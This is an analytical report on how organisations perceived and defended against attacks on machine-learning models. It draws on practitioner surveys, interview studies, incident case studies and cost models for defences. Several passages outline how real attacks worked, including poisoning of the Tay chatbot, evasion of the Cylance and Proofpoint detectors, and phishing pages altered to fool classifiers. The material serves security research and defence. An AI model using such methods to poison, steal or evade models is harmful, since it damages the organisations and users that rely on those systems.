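
| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data by querying the model) | 4 |
| Backdoor in a model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion through altered digital inputs | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

These answers also add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. Poisoning was the most common answer, which Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest may have been because of the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse. A backdoor usually involves poisoning too, so tampering with training could account for as many as 14 answers. According to the paper's text, organisations cared most about breaches of privacy, but only seven answers named inversion or membership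 inference, the two attacks that reveal training data.

Evasion, the attack that made the research field famous, received two. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports the same mismatch, with most research on attacks dealing with evasion while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. A practitioner who looked for help in the research literature would have found much of it devoted to a different problem. The Microsoft sample may exaggerate the gap a little, because none of the organisations seems to have made cars or drones, for which altered physical objects are a more obvious danger.

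The sample leaned towards cautious organisations, with ten of the 28 in cybersecurity. If so few of them protected their models, the share among ordinary companies was probably no higher. The same bias could have exaggerated how much organisations in general cared about AI security, since a cybersecurity firm is more likely than a food-processing company to tell Microsoft that it matters. The study also left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were headquartered in the United States or Europe.

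### Leaving it to the supplier

Almost all of these organisations depended on other companies' code or services. Sixteen built their models with frameworks such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, ten rented machine learning from a cloud company, and only two built their systems from scratch. Yet when asked to name the one attack that would affect them most, none chose an attack through the ML supply chain, an attack through flaws in borrowed software or an attack by a malicious supplier. Some may still have worried about their suppliers, since each could give only one answer, but the interviews suggest that many trusted them.

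Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular frameworks to have been tested and secured against attacks on models. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this expectation came from ordinary software, where an analyst can reasonably assume that a library from Google or Facebook has passed extensive security tests. An organisation that rented its machine learning expected the supplier to provide "robust algorithms and platforms". According to their paper, TensorFlow was then the only framework with consolidated guidance on ordinary software attacks, and it also linked to tools for testing models against altered inputs.

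The assumption is flawed because the thief's £200 payment at noon would still go through even if Google removed every bug from TensorFlow. A cloud company that trains the model itself can do more, such as test it against altered inputs or limit how often a customer may query it. But it may not know which payments are suspicious for a particular bank, or what the bank does with the model's answers.

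Practitioners made similar assumptions about cloud companies. One respondent to Boenisch and colleagues' survey relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's clouds to train models and store data, and hoped their default security was enough. Another, asked how the EU's data protection law had changed work with ML, replied only "checked some boxes in AWS", meaning Amazon's cloud. A participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison a model. But the model's data came from users' uploads, so an attacker could have uploaded poisoned data as an ordinary user.

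Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility for attacks on models to somebody else, such as a client or another team. The researchers did not see this with ordinary security, where people assumed the threats existed and could name their defences. For example, someone might assume that a cloud company had dealt with poisoning, even though they would never rely on it to choose a good password for them.

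There is a good argument for giving suppliers some of the security work, since they can afford specialists and a defence built into a popular framework reaches customers who would never have looked for one. Several people told Mink and colleagues that they would first look for a ready-made package or a function in Google's cloud. None of them knew of any tool for defending models, although several were available, so defences turned on by default might have achieved more than further research papers.

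Experts still disagree about who is responsible for security. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous expert disputes what they call the consensus view that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. The expert argues that the weakness lies in the whole AI system, so the organisation that deploys a model has to manage the risk. This is partly right, since a bank, for example, decides what its systems may do with a model's answers. But when customers can't see a model's training data, only the developer can practically check it for poisoning.

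### Three obstacles inside the company

Mink and colleagues recruited their 21 participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. They did not mention security in the job offer, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Nearly half the participants had not known about attacks on models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. The researchers sorted the reasons security was left out into three groups.

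Participants learned new things when a project, client, degree or compliance course required it, and these almost never covered attacks on models. One data scientist, who worked on sales forecasts and product recommendations, had taken company security courses, but they covered things like not leaving passwords on sticky notes. He had heard about people fooling image detection and posting fake reviews only by chance, for example in a podcast, and never in connection with his own work.

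Three participants had come across the subject at university. All three could describe at least one threat, but none could give a concrete defence. Anyone who wanted to learn more would mostly have found research papers, which several participants struggled to understand or apply. Only one participant, a data scientist in military intelligence, had been assigned work that explicitly included attacks on models. His clients still seldom asked for protection, and his team had to convince data suppliers that the attacks were real.

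**Engineers had no way to judge the risk.** One engineer's company let customers' programs send inputs to its models over the internet. He wasn't very worried about altered inputs because he believed an attacker would first have to break deep into the company's own systems. He was right that a break-in would be difficult, but a black-box attack doesn't require one. It needs only the queries that the company already accepted.

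Testing did not correct such mistakes. One team offered a treat to any colleague who could break a new model. This is a good way to find failures on very large numbers or unexpected formats, but an attacker searches for the input that gets the result they want. Only one participant had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored a live model for them. Some watched for drops in accuracy, which might reveal a crude poisoning attack but would probably miss a few well-disguised payments.

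**Other work came first.** An engineer who built logistics models said that project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. An analyst who worked on economic forecasts thought a bank should not give up accuracy, because it would lose money. He thought the security staff had to adapt and the modellers should carry on as before.

This argument was hard to answer. Suppose the bank processes a million honest payments a day, and a defence raises the share it wrongly refuses from 1.0% to 1.1%. The bank now refuses 1,000 more honest payments every day, and the customers complain to the team that runs the model. If the defence prevents an attack, nobody notices. Without an estimate of how likely the attack was, the team can't show that the defence was worth the extra refusals. The difficulty of judging the risk therefore also made it harder to get time and money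 for defences.

Expertise was also expensive. The data scientist in military intelligence thought adequate protection would require three or four highly paid specialists and cost millions of dollars a year in total. A large bank could afford that if it considered the danger serious, but a firm with one data scientist could not.

### Why the ordinary security process missed the models

The security development lifecycle was supposed to catch such omissions, and all 28 organisations in the Microsoft study knew the process. It had a good record in ordinary software. After Microsoft introduced it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. But many of its steps had no equivalent for machine learning.

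*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes two security practices that are hard to carry over to modern ML: checking for invalid inputs and updating software to fix security problems. A programmer can write a rule that rejects a payment of minus £50, but no simple rule can reject a thief's £200 payment at noon without also rejecting the same payment from thousands of honest customers. And after retraining a model, a bank still has to find out whether the same trick fools it.

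Siva Kumar and colleagues found gaps at nearly every other stage. Code-scanning tools look for known kinds of programming error, but attackers don't need such an error to attack a model. Security analysts rely on logs of events, such as an unfamiliar program starting on a server, and ML systems logged little that they could use. A newly found flaw in ordinary software gets a public reference number and a severity score, so that companies can check whether they are affected, but there was no comparable system for flaws in models.

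The security team would also have struggled to investigate an attack. It might need the model file, the training data, the queries or all of them, and researchers had not settled which to collect. If the bank rented the model, the supplier would hold some of this evidence. One ML engineer in the study accepted that any system could be deceived, but wanted to know how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be, questions for which the security staff had no standard answer.

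Given these technical limits, divided teams are only part of the explanation. If the bank had told its security team in 2018 to protect the fraud model, the team would have had few suitable tools and no established procedure. But because nobody was in charge, nobody demanded better tools or used the free ones that researchers had already published.

### How much practitioners knew

Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners online from July to October 2020. They named four attacks (poisoning, evasion, inversion and impersonation) and briefly explained each in case respondents knew it by another name. Of the respondents, 24% had heard of none of them. Up to half had used ordinary measures such as access control, but few had trained a model on altered examples.

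The researchers combined the answers into an awareness score from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most aware person in the survey. Half the respondents scored below 0.39, but the score can only rank respondents against each other. The 24% who knew none of the attacks are better evidence of a lack of knowledge.

The score is more useful for comparisons. It was higher among people who had worked with ML for longer, with a correlation of 0.36 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Neither a higher degree nor company size made a significant difference. Although 65% of respondents called securing their models important or very important, those who rated it more important did not know noticeably more about it. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university, while 73.5% had learned about it through practice.

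Awareness among practitioners was probably lower than in this survey. The researchers acknowledge that people already interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part. They introduced the survey as being about security and privacy and offered no payment, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link completed it. Excluding students left 83 respondents. Most worked in Europe, and 59% had between one and three years of experience with ML.

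*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and through a university's alumni network. Five of the 12 had come across a security problem in an ML project. Seven kept up with threats to ML, mostly through social media and other online sources. The answers are useful as individual experiences, but the sample is too small to show how common those experiences are in industry.

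The paper also reports that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in ML made no such difference. Its own data do not support this. Of the seven respondents who had studied security, one called it extremely relevant to ML, compared with three of the five who had not. The paper's statistical test is also incomplete. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the exact result they observed. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 had studied security, and 28 of them give that result:

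$$\frac{28}{792} \approx 0.035$$

Three other possible results are less likely still, and the test has to include them:

$$\frac{28 + 21 + 7 + 1}{792} = \frac{57}{792} \approx 0.072$$

The first number is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the correct one is not. For privacy education, the paper reports 0.001, but its own formula gives 0.177. Security training may well make people more alert to such attacks, but this survey is not evidence that it does.

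### What interviews can establish about causes

Interviews are good evidence of what people believed and how their employers organised the work. The engineer who thought attackers couldn't reach his models explained his reasoning, so the researchers could compare it with how attacks work. A handful of such cases can prove that a problem exists but can't show how common it is, and Mink and colleagues state that they aimed to find obstacles, not count them. Their participants were mostly young men on a freelancing site, who may have had less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff would.

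Causes are harder to establish, because doing so requires comparing organisations that defended their models with similar ones that did not. In the study by Mink and colleagues, 20 of 21 people had never implemented a defence, so there was almost nothing to compare. Lack of time, knowledge or a clear owner could each have been enough to prevent a defence, so removing only one might have changed nothing. The work in military intelligence combined frequent attacks with an explicit task and expert colleagues, so that case can't show which mattered most. People may also give a tactful explanation afterwards, such as a tight deadline, when their managers had judged the danger too small to justify a defence.

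The studies support each other to some extent. Researchers separately approached large organisations, start-ups, freelancers and social media users, and found people in each group who expected somebody else to protect the model. But all of this evidence depends on what participants chose to say about themselves and their employers. Microsoft, which ran the largest interview study on the subject, also sells cloud services for ML, so its interviewees may have been especially ready to say they wanted guidance from suppliers.

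Experiments with ordinary software provide stronger evidence about two of the suspected causes. In work by Naiakshina and others, which Boenisch and colleagues describe, computer science students put functionality before security and used significantly more security measures only when explicitly asked to. Even students who knew about security did not always write secure software. In an experiment by Acar and others, which Mink and colleagues cite, Android programmers who could consult only a popular question-and-answer site wrote significantly less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. If ML practitioners behave the same way, assigning security work and providing usable instructions should both help, and a general awareness campaign may achieve less.

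*SecMLOps* (2026) proposes dividing the task by role. Data engineers would have to understand attacks that enter with the data, and software engineers would follow secure coding rules. One role would coordinate the technical teams, and another would be responsible for security throughout the model's life, including monitoring and incident response. At the bank, someone would have to ask where the night-time purchases came from before the data scientists retrained the model. A small firm might have to give several of these roles to one person, who would still need the time and training for them.

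## Attacks on working models, and how organisations judged the danger

Practitioners who put off defending their models could point out that few organisations had come to obvious harm. Between 2016 and 2022 researchers repeatedly fooled commercial products that relied on machine learning, but publicly known crimes against models were rare. How sensible it was to spend money on other things depends partly on how many attacks went unrecorded.

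### Incidents from 2016 to 2022

| Target | How it worked | Harm | Crime or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot (2016) | Twitter users sent it abuse, and it learned from them | It posted racist messages | Neither; mischief by users |
| Cylance's malware detector (2019) | Researchers added text from harmless programs to malicious files | None known | Demonstration |
| Proofpoint's email filter (2019) | Researchers copied the model and practised on the copy | None known | Demonstration |
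| A malware-sharing platform (2020) | Somebody uploaded many variants of one ransomware program | Unclear | Unknown |
| Face recognition at a Chinese tax office (reported 2021) | Fraudsters animated stolen photographs | $77 million | Crime |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from the Twitter messages it received, and users soon taught it to write racist ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) points out that Microsoft let Tay update itself without anyone approving the changes. Reviewing the incoming messages and each new version would have been a small burden compared with the public embarrassment.

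Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their case studies of real attacks because people did all this by hand, without an algorithm to search for weaknesses. Microsoft classed the incident as poisoning, which seems right because the users changed the model's behaviour by supplying its training data. The news site VentureBeat reported that Tay was one of the examples in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a guide for security analysts that Microsoft released with the non-profit MITRE Corporation and 11 other organisations.

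Cylance's anti-virus product combined a model with a white list that prevented false alarms about legitimate programs. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini worked out what the white list looked for and added it to malicious files, which the product then accepted. Lowd and Meek had beaten spam filters in a similar way more than a decade earlier. Anyone could have studied Cylance's product at leisure, because anti-virus companies sell to home users. Raff and colleagues therefore consider this one of the few cases in which one of the only workable remedies was to make the model itself harder to fool.

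Proofpoint's filter wrote information about its assessment into the emails it processed. Researchers collected this information, trained a copy of the model on it, and used the copy to find messages that the real model would accept. The attack combined model stealing with evasion. The researchers did not attack the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system, which might still have stopped the messages.

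The malware-sharing case is the hardest to interpret. Security companies train detectors partly on files that people upload to shared collections. MITRE's catalogue of attacks describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to generate variants of the same file, and some of them didn't run. A detector trained on them could have learned meaningless features, but there is no public evidence that any detector got worse.

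A similar glut can arise by accident. In a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, one participant said an over-represented malware family had made a new model perform worse than the previous one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker.

The tax office used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole people's photographs, used deepfake software to make the faces respond like live ones, and invoiced the government in those people's names. They did not need the model's weights or any knowledge of how it worked. According to Raff and colleagues, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign with would have been safer than relying on a face.

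Academic demonstrations could also look more dangerous than they were. In 2020 researchers copied a commercial translation model by querying it, but only for one pair of languages. Since such services covered more than 100 languages, Raff and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times to copy a whole service. Another team printed a sticker that stopped a face recognition model from identifying a person who wore it on a hat. The sticker worked much less well against other models, and a human guard would probably notice it.

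Whether such demonstrations count as incidents depends on the definition. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm, such as injury or property damage. By that definition, the Cylance and Proofpoint researchers found vulnerabilities but did not cause incidents.

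### What 139 practitioners had seen

Companies don't tell the press about every attack, so Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in an anonymous survey whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said yes, and eight of those had seen it happen more than four times. Most of the incidents they described were not clearly attacks on a model.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
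|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even some of the five ML-specific cases may not have been attacks. One evasion case involved job applicants who sent many applications to find out what the system rewarded. The other two evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner firm's employees who were labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, so some stalled or sabotaged the work. Network security would not have stopped them, because labelling the data was their job.

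Five of the 139 respondents (3.6%) reported an attack. The share in industry could be somewhat higher, because as many as 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. If none of those 35 reported an attack, excluding them would raise the share only to 4.8%.

Respondents did not expect many attacks either. Asked how likely an attack on their AI systems was within the next 12 months, 17.2% said high or very high, and 49.6% said low or very low. Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues had also asked about the most pressing security challenges. They classed 21 of the concerns as attacks on models, 35 as ordinary security and 52 as worries about data. Many of the worries about data were as vague as "data leak".

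Respondents tended to report more defences, on a scale from 0 to 7, if they had greater past exposure (p = 0.012), thought an attack more likely (p = 0.013) or worked in organisations that were further along with AI (p = 0.004). The number of defences did not rise with the organisation's size.

All three p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result, are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing four factors makes it more likely that at least one will fall below the threshold by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the p-value for expected attacks is just above that. The link with progress in AI is the most convincing. In a separate comparison, the 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on models also reported more defences than the other 99 (p = 0.0024).

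Respondents answered every question at one point in time, so the survey's result for past exposure can't show whether the attack or the defence came first. Some organisations probably do defend themselves after an attack. But the list of defences included incident response, and an organisation that investigates incidents is also more likely to notice them.

### Why practitioners called an attack irrelevant

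Grosse and colleagues described each attack to the respondents in two sentences, without naming it, and asked why it did or did not matter to them. Three reasons for dismissing an attack came up for all four attacks the researchers analysed.

| Reason for calling the attack irrelevant | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't reach the data or query the model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
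| The attack doesn't matter for this use of the model | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Nobody would have a reason or the ability to do it | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Many of these answers make sense. One respondent trained models on clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so an outsider would have had trouble adding false records. Several replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon have been worthless. Nine people dismissed membership inference because their training data was not sensitive. If the data is already public, finding out that a record was in it reveals nothing.

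Other answers suggest that some respondents misunderstood evasion. Five who dismissed it referred to training data, for example saying that it was usually of high quality. But even perfect training data would not have stopped the thief in the earlier example from spending £200 at noon.

The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues help to explain such answers. The researchers asked their 15 participants to draw their ML systems and mark where someone might attack them. The aim was to learn the participants' mental models, the simplified pictures they used to reason about how the system worked and could fail.

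Many participants did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary break-ins. One began by discussing evasion and then said the attacker would have to know which access keys the company used. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python code, when the interviewers meant a hidden signal that a neural network had learned. Someone who thinks an attacker has to break in first may believe that passwords and access rules already deal with the problem.

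Formal education didn't guarantee a better understanding of attacks. One participant, who reported no training in security, correctly explained that somebody could send the company 100,000 images, collect the answers and train a model on them.

Participants took it for granted that someone might steal a password, but seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motivation or ability to attack their model. One, whose users could upload images, was not worried about poisoning because the company had not observed much of it. Five did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked. After discussing the subject, six of the participants said they felt insecure about it.

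One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen "plenty of cases" of criminals using gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. This suggests that some practitioners dismissed attacks because they pictured the attacker as a scientist with an algorithm, when a fraudster using trial and error was more likely.

### How much access attackers really had

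Many published attacks will not work if outsiders can't reach a model or its data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report a second survey, in which they asked 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023 what third parties could see, change or query. They compared the answers with what research papers assume.

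Research on poisoning often relied on unrealistic assumptions. An earlier review covered 16 poisoning papers. In 13 of them, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, even more. In the survey, 71.6% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Someone planting a backdoor would need access to both the training data and the live inputs, and only 4.7% of practitioners allowed outsiders to reach both.

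But an attacker can sometimes alter data before the organisation collects it. Among practitioners who kept their training data closed, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources such as the internet. Of all respondents, 48.1% trained somebody else's model further on their own data, so an attack on the supplier could have affected them too.

Evasion and model stealing usually require queries. The survey shows that organisations tended to allow either very few or as many as anyone wanted.

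| Queries an outsider could send | Practitioners | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is "too generous" to the attacker, and that the small number of vulnerable systems may help to explain why so few incidents are known. This is convincing for backdoors and for white-box evasion, which was possible in only 4.1% of cases, but less convincing for black-box attacks. The last three ranges add up to 24% of practitioners who allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for most recent black-box evasion techniques. If close to a quarter of working models were open to such attacks, a lack of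 opportunity can't be the main reason criminals seldom used them.

The second survey found no significant relationship between a practitioner's knowledge of AI security and the access their system allowed. The researchers suspect that business models or the type of application matter more in deciding how much access to allow. A bank, for example, may keep its fraud score secret only because no customer needs it. If it later sells the score to online shops, it loses the protection of secrecy, perhaps without anyone having realised that secrecy protected the model.

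### The argument that neglect was reasonable

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for sophisticated attacks where they should have been common, among web pages checked by a commercial phishing detector. The detector, which consisted of several image classifiers, examined hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and passed 9,174 that it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

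The attackers' methods were simple. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Phishers had used similar methods against text-reading software for decades. These methods don't require calculating a gradient, though Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove how a particular page was made without asking the attacker.

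A contest in 2021 suggests why criminals would choose the simple methods. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams managed all 70 combinations. The winners sent only 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team sent 9,982. By the usual academic measure, the number of queries, the winners' attack took the least effort, but that measure leaves out the time and expertise a criminal also needs. The winning attack took two experts until the last day of the 42-day contest, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did, whereas a single person finished in 12 days with 608 queries.

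Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the same argument from the defender's side in 2022. He wrote that calculating an altered input is the easier part of an attack, because the attacker also needs a tool that produces many different ones without leaving a common trace that defenders can recognise. Since many other attacks already got past detection, he saw no reason to give this kind priority.

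The model may also be only one of several obstacles. To post spam on Facebook in 2022, an attacker had to avoid looking like a bot, obtain a usable account, behave enough like an ordinary user and get past the models that examined the content. If the attacker had an even chance of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, only one attempt in 16 would succeed. Facebook usually didn't reveal which stage had caught an attacker, so the attacker learned little from each failure.

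This evidence shows that organisations had little reason to prepare for attacks that used gradient calculations, but not that their models were safe. Blurring the logo on a phishing page is still evasion, because the attacker altered an input and the model struggled to judge it. The £200 payment at noon would also be a simple tactic, but the bank would still lose the money.

Raff and colleagues put the economic argument into a formula. Suppose a model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and training it to resist them lowers its accuracy by $z$. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the resistant one gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. If an ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, the average cost per decision is

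$$\text{ordinary model:} \quad c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{resistant model:} \quad (1-A+z)\,\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big]$$

When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the resistant model is cheaper only if

$$z < A\,p$$

If the model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit is less than a hundredth of a point. The defence in the earlier example, which made the bank refuse an extra 0.1% of honest payments, would be worthwhile only if roughly one payment in 1,000 was an attack. These figures leave out the extra computation needed to train a resistant model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal amount.

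The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a criminal may already have moved the money abroad. In general the resistant model is worthwhile if

$$z < \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

If one input in 10,000 is an attack but each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, a loss of up to 0.94 points is acceptable for the model. That is almost the same as the limit when attacks are 100 times more common but cost no more than ordinary mistakes. A firm therefore needs to know both how common attacks are and how much a successful one costs before it can use the formula. Raff and colleagues assessed the different attacks partly by judgement, and they put the probability of poisoning at close to zero.

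They also recommend protections outside the model, most of which don't reduce its accuracy. Applied to the bank, each has limits.

| Protection | What it does | Where it would fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Signing each training record and its label cryptographically | Reveals any later change to either | A gang's genuine night-time purchases would carry valid signatures |
| Adding controlled randomness to the answers | Makes it harder to learn about one person's record | The bank's scores become less accurate |
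| Restricting who can query the model | Makes repeated testing slower and riskier | A thief with several stolen cards already has access |
| Retraining regularly | Limits how long a successful trick is useful | A thief needs only an afternoon |
| Rechecking a random sample of decisions | Shows how common attacks are | Investigators may not recognise an attack |

Ordinary precautions would have helped in many real cases. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents from published and newly collected reports, and traced many of them to failures to follow established security and privacy practices. They suggest that controlling access may help against direct attacks on AI, but found little research on what works best.

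Raff and colleagues recommend extra protection against attacks on models for governments, for banks and other targets that offer a large reward, and for companies whose models other firms build into their products. They also expect the danger to grow as ordinary security improves, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. By this advice, the bank in these examples should assess its models and strengthen the ones most at risk.

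### Attacks that nobody counts

The argument for waiting relies on the small number of known attacks, and an attack becomes known only if someone notices it and tells others. The share of organisations that appear in the record is therefore

$$\text{recorded} = \text{attacked} \times \text{chance of noticing} \times \text{chance of telling}$$

The danger was small if the 3.6% from the survey reflects every attack, but the true figure would be 36% if respondents noticed and described only one attack in ten, and nobody knows which is closer. Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners in their survey to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers were spread evenly around 50, and they decided that the answers had too little information to use.

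Some attacks are easier to notice than others. Customers often alert a bank to fraudulent payments that its model missed. A company whose model has been copied may have seen only normal queries, perhaps even paid ones. Membership inference also leaves no damaged file or missing money. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to understate thefts of models and data relative to evasion.

The phishing study has a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A capable attacker would try to make the detector confidently wrong, and a page that succeeded would not have reached the analysts. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they would probably have missed changes too small to see. Their study is good evidence that simple tricks were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were rare.

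Companies that do notice an attack may keep it to themselves. Two large multinationals declined to be interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues after assessing the risk of talking to outsiders. Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. These figures are from several years later, when the subject was much better known.

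The possibility of hidden attacks can't justify unlimited spending, because someone could always claim there are more. Large losses also tend to show up, even when nobody knows the cause. If altered payments had been costing a bank millions, its fraud losses would have risen, and somebody would have asked why.

An organisation can also measure part of what it doesn't know. Suppose the bank rechecks 3,000 randomly chosen payments that its model approved and finds no attack among them. If the true rate $p$ were 0.1% or higher, the probability of finding none would be at most

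$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The bank could then be about 95% confident that fewer than one approved payment in 1,000 is an attack, provided its investigators recognise attacks. It could use that upper limit in the cost formula.

Few organisations seem to have done anything like this. For most of them, it was probably reasonable not to pay for resistant models, given what such models cost and how little need criminals had to attack models. Not checking at all is harder to defend, because a firm that had never asked who could query its models, or what harm a wrong answer could do, had no way of knowing whether it needed a resistant model.

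### Gartner's 30%

According to VentureBeat, the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2019 that 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or altered inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the forecast as 30% of cyberattacks by 2022, a much stronger claim. That version was almost certainly wrong, because nothing in the record suggests that almost a third of all cyberattacks used these methods.

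The version about attacks on AI is harder to judge, because "AI cyberattacks" has no fixed meaning. If the term covers only attacks that work through a model, nearly all involve one of the three methods and the share should be close to 100%. If it covers any attack on an organisation that runs a model, it includes every phishing email sent to a bank that uses one, and the share falls towards zero. A figure of 30% makes sense only under a definition between these two, such as attacks on the computers, data and models that make up an AI system.

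The survey of 139 practitioners comes closest to that, since it asked about circumventions of AI systems in general. Of the 24 people who had seen one, five (21%) described poisoning or evasion. The share rises to 33% if we leave out the nine people whose answers were too unclear to classify, and to 58% if all nine had seen attacks on models. If the two self-driving cases among the five were accidents, it falls to 12.5%. Gartner's forecast can therefore look too high, too low or about right, depending on how we treat the unclear answers in this small survey. The survey also counts people rather than attacks, and some people may have seen many more attacks than others.

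Public databases can't settle the question either. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections, whose sizes in July 2026 ranged from 31 entries to more than 16,600. Most relied on news stories instead of reports from the organisations involved, and many included cases of bias or misuse in which nobody had attacked the AI system.

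Databases of this kind show what journalists found worth reporting. A chatbot that posts racist messages is more likely to be reported than a fraud model that approves a few hundred bad payments. Even with full records, someone would have to decide whether a gang that sends 1,000 altered payments has carried out one attack or 1,000. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI chose the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for a common way to describe AI security incidents. That may make future counts comparable, but attacks from before 2023 that nobody recorded will still be missing.

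## How far security rose on the agenda, 2019 to 2026

Surveys can record whether organisations worry about AI security and what they do about it, although nobody has a reliable count of attacks on models. As early as 2020, about six in ten respondents at companies using AI called cybersecurity a relevant risk, but the share working to reduce it hardly changed between 2019 and 2022. The best evidence that organisations were doing more to reduce the risk comes from 2024 and 2025. There is much less information about staff and budgets.

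McKinsey has the longest record. It has asked companies about AI risks since 2019, including in *The state of AI in 2021* (2021). It also runs a separate survey on "responsible AI", meaning the policies and controls meant to make AI accurate, fair, private and secure. The results appear in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) and *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) cover a narrower practice, checking the security of AI tools before using them. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) and *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) cover British businesses.

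| Year | Question | Respondents | Recognition | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cybersecurity as a risk of AI (McKinsey) | People at organisations using AI | – | 48% |
| 2020 | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | 63% in developed economies, 59% in emerging ones | – |
| 2021 | As in 2019 | 1,013 people at organisations using AI | 57% in developed economies, 47% in emerging ones | – |
| 2022 | As in 2019 | 744 people at organisations using AI | – | 51% |
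| 2023 | Cybersecurity as a risk of generative AI (McKinsey) | People at organisations using AI | 53% | 38% |
| 2024 | Cybersecurity as a risk of AI (Stanford HAI and McKinsey) | Business leaders outside China | 66% | 53% |
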